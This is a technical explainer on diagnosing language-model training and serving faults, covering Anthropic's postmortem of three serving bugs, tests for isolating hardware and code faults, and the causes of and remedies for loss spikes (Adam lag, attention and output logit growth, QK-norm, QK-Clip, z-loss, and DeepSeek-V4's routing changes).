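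Comparing the visible text of two chat templates can miss a difference in tokenization, because one system may encode a role marker as a single special token while another splits the same text into ordinary tokens.

The last check in the table also separates a training fault from a serving fault. If the end token has a high probability but the text continues, the server is probably failing to stop generation. If the probability is low, the training data or mask is the more likely cause. A common mistake is to pad short examples with the end token. A mask that excludes all the padding then also excludes the real end token, so the model never learns to stop.

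A loss mask can also cause trouble when it works as intended. The Llama 3 team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. When special formatting tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model sometimes repeated text at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that training was raising the probability of the same tokens in the preferred response and lowering it in the rejected one. The team excluded these tokens from the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the end token normally has to count towards the loss.

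### Anthropic's three serving bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how deployment faults made several Claude models worse without any change to their weights.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

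A separate configuration error, introduced on August 25, produced the garbled text. On servers using Google's TPU chips, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug was in the step that selects the most probable tokens before sampling. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. When they corrected the precision problem the following August and removed the workaround, they exposed a deeper fault in the fast, approximate search for the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain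 batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools changed the behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two other models, and eventually replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since added checks for unexpected characters and decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. From the outside, the symptoms looked like incoherent failure, but such output is weak evidence of how well training went until someone has run the same weights on a different system.

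### Three tests

Engineers can separate most of these causes by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Test | If the problem disappears | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same step on other machines | Data and code are unlikely causes, and the original hardware is the main suspect | Rules out a fault confined to the original machines during that step |
| Compare with a simple reference implementation | Rules out the weights and input as sufficient causes, and points to the optimised code | Makes a bug in the optimised code unlikely for that input |
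| Run the same checkpoint in another serving engine | Rules out damaged weights, and points to the original engine or its settings | Makes an engine bug unlikely, but leaves the weights and the prompt format |

A replay needs the same checkpoint, batch and random seeds, with deterministic calculations. Otherwise a spike may disappear by chance. The checkpoint should also predate any suspected corruption, because healthy machines would otherwise continue training from damaged weights. The K2-Horizon spike returned in five of six attempts, so it doesn't look like a passing hardware fault, although a permanently faulty machine could have caused it if every attempt used the same hardware.

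Wan and colleagues find a single bad machine by replaying the job on small groups of machines, then regrouping the machines and replaying it again. Suppose 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, are first split into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and only the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. The machines are then regrouped by their remainder after division by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups. This method works if there is only one bad machine and its fault appears in both replays.

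ByteDance needed the group replay for only 1.2% of failures across 19 large jobs. Removing machines that live monitoring had flagged resolved 32.5%, retrying resolved 22.7%, and reversing recent code changes resolved 9.2%, so it makes sense to try these simpler measures first.

For the reference comparison, both implementations should receive identical weights and token IDs. The comparison should cover gradients as well as outputs, because a bug may affect only the backward pass. The Llama 3 team found several numerical faults by comparing the loss across different ways of dividing the same training among processors. If the outputs differ, the next step is to find the first component where they diverge. *Ekka* (2026) automates this search for serving software by matching up the two systems' intermediate values.

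Training runs on different chips shouldn't be expected to match exactly. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that at Meta, tens of models trained on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs matched to within 0.3% in training loss. A much larger gap would deserve investigation, though a rare fault could still be present when the gap is small.

The serving test should also start from token numbers, so that a template error can't affect only one engine. Repeating it from ordinary text then tests the template. Comparing token probabilities is better than comparing finished answers, because one tiny difference can change all the text that follows. When outputs change after a speed-up, Verma recommends this kind of comparison against the original 16-bit version. Small differences between engines are normal, though they can destabilise reinforcement learning. The test should use realistic traffic,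 since a test that sent one prompt at a time could have missed Anthropic's token-selection bug.

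## Loss spikes from steps too large for the curvature

Even when the hardware and code are working correctly, the loss can spike because the optimiser's steps are too large. The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current weights, so a long step can carry the weights past the low point to where the loss is higher and the slope is steeper. The steeper slope then makes the next step even longer.

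### The stability threshold

Take a single weight $\theta$ with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The constant $\lambda$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\lambda\theta_t = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

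Each step multiplies the weight by $1-\alpha\lambda$. If $\alpha\lambda$ is below 1, the weight approaches zero from one side. If $\alpha\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots zero but lands closer to it than before. At exactly 2, the weight jumps back and forth between two points, and above 2, each step takes it further from zero. The highest stable curvature is therefore $2/\alpha$.

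With a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature threshold is 4. On a bowl with curvature 5, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and the loss grows 2.25-fold at every step. The loss never recovers, because the bowl has the same curvature everywhere. In a network, the curvature of the loss differs by direction and changes as the weights move.

### A spike with two weights

A loss spike that recovers can occur in a model with only two weights. Suppose their product should equal 1, with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. The points where $w_1w_2=1$ are all minima, and they form a valley. The curvature across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so it varies from one minimum to another. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below $2/0.5=4$. The curvature is 4.25 at (2, 0.5), which is above this limit, and 2 at (1, 1).

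Writing $e = w_1w_2-1$ for the error, one step changes the weights to

$$w_1' = w_1-\alpha e\,w_2, \qquad w_2' = w_2-\alpha e\,w_1$$

The error is zero at exactly (2, 0.5) and nothing moves, so the run below starts nearby, at (2, 0.55), with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.0073 |
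| 11 | 1.91 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.0202 |
| 25 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.0022 |
| Limit | 1.86 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0 |

The product jumps from one side of 1 to the other, and the loss quadruples before it falls. The weights settle where the curvature is about 3.76, just below the threshold of 4.

The algebra shows why the bouncing ends. Subtracting the squares of the two updated weights gives

$$w_1'^2-w_2'^2 = (1-\alpha^2e^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2)$$

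When the error is moderate, each step makes the two weights more equal in size, which moves them toward the flattest part of the valley. Larger errors speed this up to a point, but once $\alpha\lvert e\rvert$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, the difference grows instead and the run can diverge.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives a more extreme example with the same loss function and a learning rate of 0.95. When the weights start near (1.6, 0.4), the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, below the threshold of 2.11.

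A similar effect keeps real networks from diverging as soon as they reach the threshold. Farid trained a very small transformer (transformers are the usual architecture for language models) with plain gradient descent at many learning rates. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final curvature in the steepest direction was typically 7% above the threshold of $2/\alpha$, so crossing the threshold is not enough to predict a spike.

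Until recently, curvature was hard to measure in models of realistic size. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) estimate it by searching for the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's proposed update would raise the loss. This usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. In checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, curvature fell quickly early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and mid-training. The learning rate was falling over the same period, which raised the curvature at which training becomes unstable, so the run was not necessarily getting closer to instability.

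### How Adam changes the condition

Because Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, its running estimate of gradient size, a single weight has an effective learning rate of about $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat v}$. The condition for stability becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\,\lambda < 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

The factor on the right comes from momentum. When a weight bounces across a valley, its gradient keeps changing sign, and averaging the gradients cancels much of the movement. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the limit rises from 2 to 38.

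Bai, Zhou and colleagues checked this in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2026), using the loss $\theta^2/2$, whose curvature is always 1. Gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss spiked at much lower learning rates, and each spike occurred when $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat v}$ reached about 38.

Adam reaches that point as the weight nears the minimum, because the gradient shrinks, $\hat v$ shrinks with it, and the effective learning rate grows even though $\alpha$ is unchanged. Once the weight starts to bounce, the gradients grow again, but $v$ rises only when the new squared gradient exceeds $v$. If $v$ still reflects much larger past gradients, it keeps falling while the gradients rise.

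In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective learning rate crossed the threshold at step 782. The estimate $\sqrt{v}$ kept falling by about 0.5% a step until step 845, which raised the effective learning rate by another 37%. By then the gradients had become large enough to raise the estimate, and the loss recovered. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the estimate followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated slightly but did not spike.

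The estimate can also lag behind a sudden jump in the gradient. If a gradient is ten times $\sqrt{v}$, one step raises $\sqrt{v}$ by only 5% with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but to 2.4 times its previous value with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports this kind of lag in the layer that first processes image patches, where a measure of the mismatch between the gradient and the estimate jumped one to eight steps before the loss did.

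### Tests on language models

Bai and colleagues then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on an artificial reasoning task, using $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, $v$ in the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers shrank to 0.999 of its previous value at each step, as it would if new gradients contributed almost nothing.

To predict the spikes, the researchers measured curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling. Measuring curvature only in the steepest direction gives false alarms, because the weights may not be moving that way. In a small test network, curvature in that direction crossed the threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. In the 10-million-weight model, random batches made the measurement along the gradient noisy, so the researchers required it to exceed the threshold for three steps in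 a row. This matched all seven spikes. However, the test for each step uses the measurement from the next step, so the match is better evidence about the cause than about how much warning an engineer would get.

The larger test used a model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Its loss spiked repeatedly with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and less often with lower values. In one representative spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold, and the gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 also reduced the spikes in the smaller model.

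These experiments are good evidence that lag in $v$ causes spikes when $\beta_2$ is 0.999. They are weaker evidence about current large runs, which commonly use 0.95. The formal proof covers only a one-dimensional bowl, and Bai and colleagues found the curvature measurements too demanding for models much above 200 million weights.

### Changes of batch size

In many runs, engineers increase the batch size during training because larger batches use the hardware better and average out more noise. They often raise the learning rate at the same time, in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size multiplies the learning rate by about 1.41 in a single step.

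In *COPUS*, a system that adjusts the batch size automatically, Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) saw loss spikes at these transitions in models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They attribute the spikes to the higher learning rate combined with a second-moment estimate that still reflects the old batch size. The jump in learning rate is a convincing cause. The role of the lag is less clear, because a larger batch usually gives smaller gradients, so an outdated $v$ would be too large and would shorten the steps for a while. If noise makes up most of the gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ eventually falls by a factor of 1.41, which together with the 1.41-fold rise in the learning rate doubles the effective learning rate. An outdated $v$ would be too small after a sudden cut in batch size, because the gradients usually get larger.

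COPUS at most doubles the batch size in one change. All its loss spikes disappeared within a few steps, so a brief spike right after a planned change is a poor reason to roll back.

### Remedies and what they cost

Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, protects the start of a run. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that curvature was very high just after the first update and then fell steeply. When they cut warm-up to 16 steps, the loss of models with 93 and 170 million weights spiked or plateaued near the end of warm-up, even with gradient clipping and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The spikes were higher at higher learning rates. Over most of the range they tried, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate.

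How long the warm-up must last depends on the run. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that a warm-up over 1–5% of training left the loss unstable, while 10% made it noticeably smoother. Warm-up also slows learning at the start. A linear warm-up over 10% of a run lowers the sum of its learning rates by 5%, compared with using the peak rate throughout. Warm-up does not prevent a spike halfway through the run, long after the learning rate has reached its peak.

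Halving the learning rate doubles the threshold, but it also slows learning while the rate stays low. Even a gradual decay does not guarantee stability. Bai and colleagues proved that on their one-dimensional bowl, with $\beta_2$ close enough to 1, a learning rate that falls as a power of the step number (more slowly than $1/t$) cannot keep Adam stable throughout. The estimate $\sqrt{v}$ can shrink exponentially, which is faster than the learning rate falls.

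Lowering $\beta_2$ takes no extra computation and doesn't change the learning rate, so it is the natural first choice for a run still using 0.999. However, it makes $v$ noisier, because at $\beta_2 = 0.9$ the average covers only about ten steps and a few unusual batches can change the step size. It also may not be enough to stabilize training. *Spike No More* (2023) reports that a standard model with 13 billion parameters remained unstable at 0.95.

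The right value of $\beta_2$ may also depend on the momentum setting, $\beta_1$. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, varied both settings in six small models and found that spikes stopped when $1-\beta_2$ was large enough relative to $1-\beta_1$. For a one-layer transformer trained on modular division, their fitted boundary implies that avoiding spikes requires $\beta_2$ below about 0.73 when $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and below about 0.97 when $\beta_1 = 0.99$. Bai and colleagues give $\beta_1$ a much smaller role, because $v$ can shrink far enough to overcome any fixed benefit from momentum. Tang and colleagues measured the effect directly, but values from a model this small are not a reliable guide to settings for a large run.

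Gradient clipping takes little compute and limits the damage from a sudden large gradient. But when $v$ has been shrinking, the instability builds up while the gradients are small, so clipping has no effect until the spike has started. It then holds down the large gradients that would have raised $v$ again. A low clipping threshold also reduces the influence of unusual batches, even when they contain something worth learning.

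Researchers even disagree about whether to raise or lower $\epsilon$, the constant that Adam adds to $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Bai and colleagues removed a spike in one of their small networks by raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when the spike began, because a larger $\epsilon$ limits how far the effective learning rate can grow. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the instability to correlations between successive gradients and suggests lowering $\epsilon$, but warns that this works badly with low-precision numbers.

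### Whether the largest runs spike for this reason

*K2-V2* says that spikes in large language models often come from aggressive learning-rate schedules and lag in Adam's averages. But it tracks only the loss, the gradient norm and the size of the weights, none of which measures curvature. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* also kept spiking with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, where lag should be much shorter. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since 0.95 still leaves some lag and the learning rate stayed at its peak.

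Spikes with other causes can look the same on a loss curve. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, produced spikes in a simple linear model with constant curvature by training it on data in which a few features vary far more than the rest. Gradient noise from small batches was enough to cause these spikes near the highest workable learning rate, which was below $2/\lambda$. Chen and colleagues trace another kind of spike to growing logits and rounding error. Farid considers the cause of spikes in large pre-training runs an open question.

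A successful remedy doesn't establish the cause either. A lower learning rate also slows the growth of logits, which may be why the spikes stop. Kalra and colleagues' method could provide better evidence if someone used it to measure the largest safe learning rate repeatedly in the steps before a spike in a large run. If that rate drifted down to the actual one while $v$ was shrinking, that would support the lag explanation. A sudden drop at the spike would fit almost any cause, because whenever a step raises the loss, the largest safe rate is by definition below the actual one.

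## Loss spikes from growing logits, rounding error and expert routing

Some loss spikes start in a particular part of the network, where they leave distinctive signs. The scores inside an attention layer can grow until each token draws on only one other token. The scores for output tokens can drift so far from zero that 16-bit numbers are too coarse to distinguish them. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, a handful of extreme values can disrupt both the calculation and the choice of experts.

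### Growing attention logits

An attention layer has many heads, each of which gathers information from other tokens in its own way. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for every token it can draw on. The attention logit for a pair of tokens is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the logits into weights, and the head uses those weights to average information from the tokens.

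If the queries and keys both triple in size, the logits become nine times as large. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, but logits of 18, 9 and 0 give the first token 99.99%, leaving almost nothing for the other tokens. The head then has trouble recovering, because a small change in the first logit moves that token's weight about 1,800 times less than before.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. The logits grew because the queries and keys got larger, not because they pointed in more similar directions. Larger models failed at lower learning rates. By extrapolating from the logits of smaller models, the researchers correctly predicted that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. (Their runs diverged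 slowly, so the results say less about brief spikes.)

The largest logit in each head is therefore worth recording throughout a run. *Motif 3* (2026) explains that this takes almost no extra work, because fast attention software already tracks the maximum while computing the softmax.

### QK-norm

QK-norm, the change that ended the spikes in Marin's 32B run, divides each query and key by its root-mean-square size before multiplying them:

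$$z_{ij} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{d}}\;\frac{q_i}{\text{RMS}(q_i)}\cdot\frac{k_j}{\text{RMS}(k_j)}$$

Each normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed $\gamma\sqrt{d}$, however large the original queries and keys become. With 128 entries per head, the limit is $11.3\gamma$. QK-norm let Wortsman and colleagues train a model with 1.2 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the usual rate for large models.

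The limit rises as the gain $\gamma$ grows. In *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for small language models, $\gamma$ is a single learned number, while other models learn a gain for every entry of the vectors. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, describes how learned gains can undermine QK-norm. Without QK-norm, growing attention scales led to sudden jumps in the gradient norm and the loss. With it, the gains kept growing, but the instability was harder to see because the loss stayed almost flat and the gradient norm rose only later. The team removed the learned gains and applied weight decay to the one scaling coefficient that remained in each head.

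Logits don't always keep growing. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest logit in a model with 400 million weights rose slowly and then levelled off.

The choice of which numbers to normalise together also matters. *SwiftQK* (2026) notes that several recent families of open models normalise across the whole layer instead of separately within each head. In a layer with 32 heads, one head could take up nearly all the permitted length, and its logits could reach 32 times the limit for separate normalisation. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that logits grew persistently with layer-wise normalisation under Muon, a newer optimiser, and that normalising each head separately suppressed this growth. Wortsman and colleagues also got better results from the per-head version. Normalising per head also avoids the extra communication that layer-wise normalisation requires when several processors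 share a layer.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have equal strength, whereas a few directions usually dominate Adam's updates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) suggests that Muon's broader updates are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong in the query and key matrices. Attention multiplies the two matrices, so growth in one compounds growth in the other. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the largest logits did soon pass 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion weights.

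Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Ordinary QK-norm did not suit its attention design, which saves memory by never building the full keys when generating text. Capping the logits directly would not have stopped the queries and keys from growing.

The team instead shrank the weights that produce them, a method it calls QK-Clip. After each optimiser step, the software checks the largest logit $S_h$ that each head produced in the current batch. If $S_h$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, it rescales that head's query and key matrices:

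$$W_q \leftarrow W_q\sqrt{\tau/S_h}, \qquad W_k \leftarrow W_k\sqrt{\tau/S_h}$$

The limit was 100. For a head with a largest logit of 400, the software would halve both matrices, which brings the same logit back to 100. (In Kimi K2 all heads share one part of the key, so the software leaves that part alone and shrinks the matching part of the query by the full factor.)

The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads exceeded the limit at least once. After that none did, so QK-Clip had no further effect. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and omits only the very beginning of training.

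This record is impressive, especially compared with the 376 spikes in the logs of the largest K2-Horizon model. It is weaker evidence that clipping was responsible, because the unclipped run with exploding logits used a much smaller model. The team also tested whether clipping does harm by training two models with 3 billion weights, one clipped at a strict limit of 30 and one unclipped. Their losses were almost the same throughout.

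QK-Clip does not always stabilise training at high learning rates. In *Musec* (2026), small models did better in one comparison when trained with Muon and QK-Clip than with Muon alone, but their loss still oscillated. Some other runs failed to converge. A high learning rate can destabilise more than the attention logits.

Direct comparisons between QK-norm and QK-Clip disagree. *QK-Normed MLA* adapts QK-norm to the memory-saving attention that Kimi K2 uses, and reports lower logits and fewer large gradient spikes than with QK-Clip. In *DriveZero* (2026), a vision model for driving had a largest logit of 5,125 with QK-norm and 995 with QK-Clip, whose limit was 1,000. The clipped model also changed less when the team converted it to 16-bit numbers. These results depend on the limit chosen for QK-Clip and the gains in QK-norm, so neither comparison shows which method is better in general. Per-head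 QK-norm is the simpler choice where the architecture allows it. The largest models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) normalise queries and keys this way and use Muon without QK-Clip.

Attention can also fail because of rounding errors. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that traced one failure partly to FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. The rounding errors were biased in one direction, so they built up in the weights instead of cancelling out.

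### Output logits that drift together

The output layer is the last matrix in a language model. It holds one vector $e_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying that vector by the network's final state $h$ gives the token's logit. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, the gradients for these vectors add up to zero:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = h\sum_i (p_i-y_i) = 0$$

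This holds because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the $y$ values. Suppose the model gives "mat" 66.5%, "sofa" 24.5% and "roof" 9.0%, "mat" is correct, and $h$ is the number 1. The gradients are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Plain gradient descent raises the logit of "mat" by exactly as much as it lowers the other two combined, so the average logit does not change.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each gradient by its recent size. On the first step, the logit of "mat" rises by about the learning rate $\alpha$ while the other two each fall by the same amount, so the average falls by about $\alpha/3$. In a real vocabulary, the imbalance arises because some tokens appear much more often than others. Rare tokens have small running estimates of gradient size, so Adam enlarges their updates more. Over a long run, the average can drift far. Wortsman and colleagues saw output logits become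 very negative towards the end of training.

In exact arithmetic, this drift would be harmless. If every logit changes by the same amount $c$, the change cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The loss stays the same, and so does the gradient that the output layer sends back to the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues therefore investigated rounding error as the source of the harm.

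Large runs do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $2^{e-7}$ apart, so the gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, 0.5 between 64 and 128, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

Logits of 100.3 and 100.6 therefore both round to 100.5. If these were the only two tokens, their exact probabilities would be 42.6% and 57.4%, but after rounding each gets 50%. Logits of 0.3 and 0.6 would have kept their difference almost perfectly. Softmax software usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, but this happens after the rounding, so it can't recover the difference. Rounding is more harmful when the average logit is large compared with the spread between logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between them.

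### Late divergence in small models

Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, using 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Two of the runs had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then, in the run with the higher learning rate, the evaluation loss rose steadily without recovering while the output logits grew faster and faster. The researchers call this a "time-bomb" spike, although it is a divergence.

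Short pilot runs can miss the problem. In models with 28 million weights, runs of 4 billion tokens ended before the severe growth began, and the damage worsened as the researchers extended training towards 16 billion tokens.

To test whether rounding was the cause, they trained more of these small models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. The table shows how many runs out of five diverged late.

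| Output layer | Learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 for calculation and storage | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| bfloat16 for calculation, 32-bit storage | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 32-bit for both | – | – | – | 0 |

Logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but the loss stayed stable. This is good evidence that logit growth destabilized the bfloat16 runs through rounding error, at least in these models. Just before each bfloat16 run failed, the gap between its 16-bit logits and a 32-bit recalculation had grown by orders of magnitude. Engineers could watch for the same sign in a large run by occasionally recalculating the logits in 32-bit precision from the same final states.

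A short rollback is unlikely to help here. The drift builds up over a long stretch of training, so a checkpoint from a few hundred steps earlier already contains most of it.

### Four ways to protect the output layer

The most direct remedy is to compute the output layer in 32-bit precision. The logits still drift, but rounding no longer erases the differences between them. This is also the slowest remedy, because the output layer is one of the largest multiplications in the model, and 32-bit logits take twice the memory of 16-bit ones.

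Google's PaLM team introduced a much cheaper remedy called z-loss. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda(\ln Z)^2, \quad \text{where } Z=\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding $c$ to every logit adds $c$ to $\ln Z$, so the penalty pushes the average logit toward zero. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.01 when $\ln Z$ is 10 and 1 when it is 100, which is as large as the entire loss of a well-trained model.

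Centring removes the drift by subtracting the average of all the output vectors from each of them after every training step. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the model's predictions.

Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer with momentum SGD, which follows a running average of the gradient without dividing it by the gradient's size. The updates then keep their zero sum, and the rest of the model can still use AdamW. Momentum SGD also needs less memory. However, it takes much smaller steps for rare tokens than Adam does, so the researchers had to raise the momentum from 0.9 to 0.99.

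In the 28-million-weight models, z-loss, centring and momentum SGD each prevented late divergence in all five runs at a learning rate of 0.1 with 32-bit storage. All three also kept the rounding error small. A harder test used 404-million-weight models with the same spike-prone normalisation as the batch-skipping experiments. The table shows the final evaluation loss, with an asterisk where the loss spiked and did not recover.

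| Method | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW alone | 3.295 | 11.006* | 28.241* |
| Centring | 3.172 | 5.144* | 7.115* |
| z-loss | 3.161 | 3.289 | 6.588* |
| Momentum SGD (0.99) | 3.186 | 3.169 | 3.167 |

Momentum SGD was the only one of these that still worked at the highest rates, but z-loss did slightly better at 0.1. The ranking also depends on the number format. When the output layer used bfloat16 for storage as well as calculation, momentum SGD ended with a noticeably higher loss than z-loss or centring.

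In five runs at a learning rate of 0.15, adding z-loss to AdamW lowered the average final loss from 3.92 to 3.21 but did not reduce the share of steps that counted as spikes.

All of these models are small, and the learning rates are far higher than in normal training. The peak rate for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model was 0.0002, one five-hundredth of 0.1. The late-divergence experiments also used no weight decay, which delays the failure, and a small batch size, which seemed to bring it forward. Wortsman and colleagues found that weight decay alone reduced the problem in their larger models. So it is unclear how often output drift would ruin a large run with ordinary settings. Z-loss is still a sensible precaution for a long run because it takes so little extra computation and has long been used in large models. Momentum SGD needs a test at larger scale first.

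### Routing and extreme values in DeepSeek-V4

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for each token, and only the experts with the highest scores process that token. When two experts' scores are close, a tiny change can replace one expert with the other and abruptly change the layer's output.

The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, and most of its layers choose six of 384 experts for each token. Its developer, DeepSeek-AI, ran into repeated loss spikes during training. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint restored the run for a while, but the spikes returned. They consistently occurred alongside extreme values in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make those values more common.

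The first remedy, anticipatory routing, uses slightly old weights to choose experts. If the delay is ten steps, then at step 500 the software fetches the batch for step 510, works out which experts the current router would choose, and stores the choices. At step 510, it sends each token to the experts chosen earlier but uses the latest weights for the rest of the calculation. A sudden change in the network therefore can't immediately redirect the tokens, which presumably stops the change and the redirection from reinforcing each other.

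Working out the choices in advance makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek-AI does it only after a loss spike. When the software detects a spike, it rolls training back a short way, switches on anticipatory routing for a period, and then returns to normal training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this added negligible time over the whole run and the model performed no worse.

The second remedy limits the extreme values themselves. Each expert uses a function called SwiGLU, which computes two sets of numbers from its input, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them:

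$$\text{SwiGLU} = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\,u$$

If $g$ and $u$ both reach 50, the result is about 2,500. DeepSeek-AI kept $u$ between −10 and 10 and capped $g$ at 10, so the result cannot exceed about 100. The gate $g$ needs no lower limit, because the fraction is close to zero when $g$ is very negative.

DeepSeek-AI found that clamping removed the outliers without making the model worse, but it says that why both methods work is an open question. Rolling back and changing the routing at the same time also makes it hard to tell how many spikes a rollback alone would have fixed.

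*DeepSeek-V4* describes another source of instability outside the experts. The model carries information between layers in four parallel streams, and each layer mixes them. With unrestricted mixing, training often became unstable as the number of layers grew. A mixture that enlarges the signal by 10% per layer would enlarge it more than 300-fold over the model's 61 layers. DeepSeek-AI restricted the mixing weights to a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, so mixing can average the streams but cannot amplify them.

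The router needs separate monitoring because the loss is a poor indicator of how well it is working. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* gives the example of LongCat-Flash, whose developers tracked how similar the router's weights were for different experts. If the weights for two experts become nearly identical, the router can no longer distinguish between them. The developers also compared the gradients from predicting text with those from the extra objective that spreads tokens evenly across experts, to check whether the balancing objective was starting to dominate.

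### Precision and mid-run clipping in InfiX-V1

*InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of the model's loss spikes to low precision and extreme activations. The model has 209 billion weights, with 14 billion active for each token, and trained on 13.4 trillion tokens. Most of its arithmetic used bfloat16, but its developer, InfiX AI, kept a few small calculations in 32-bit precision with negligible overhead.

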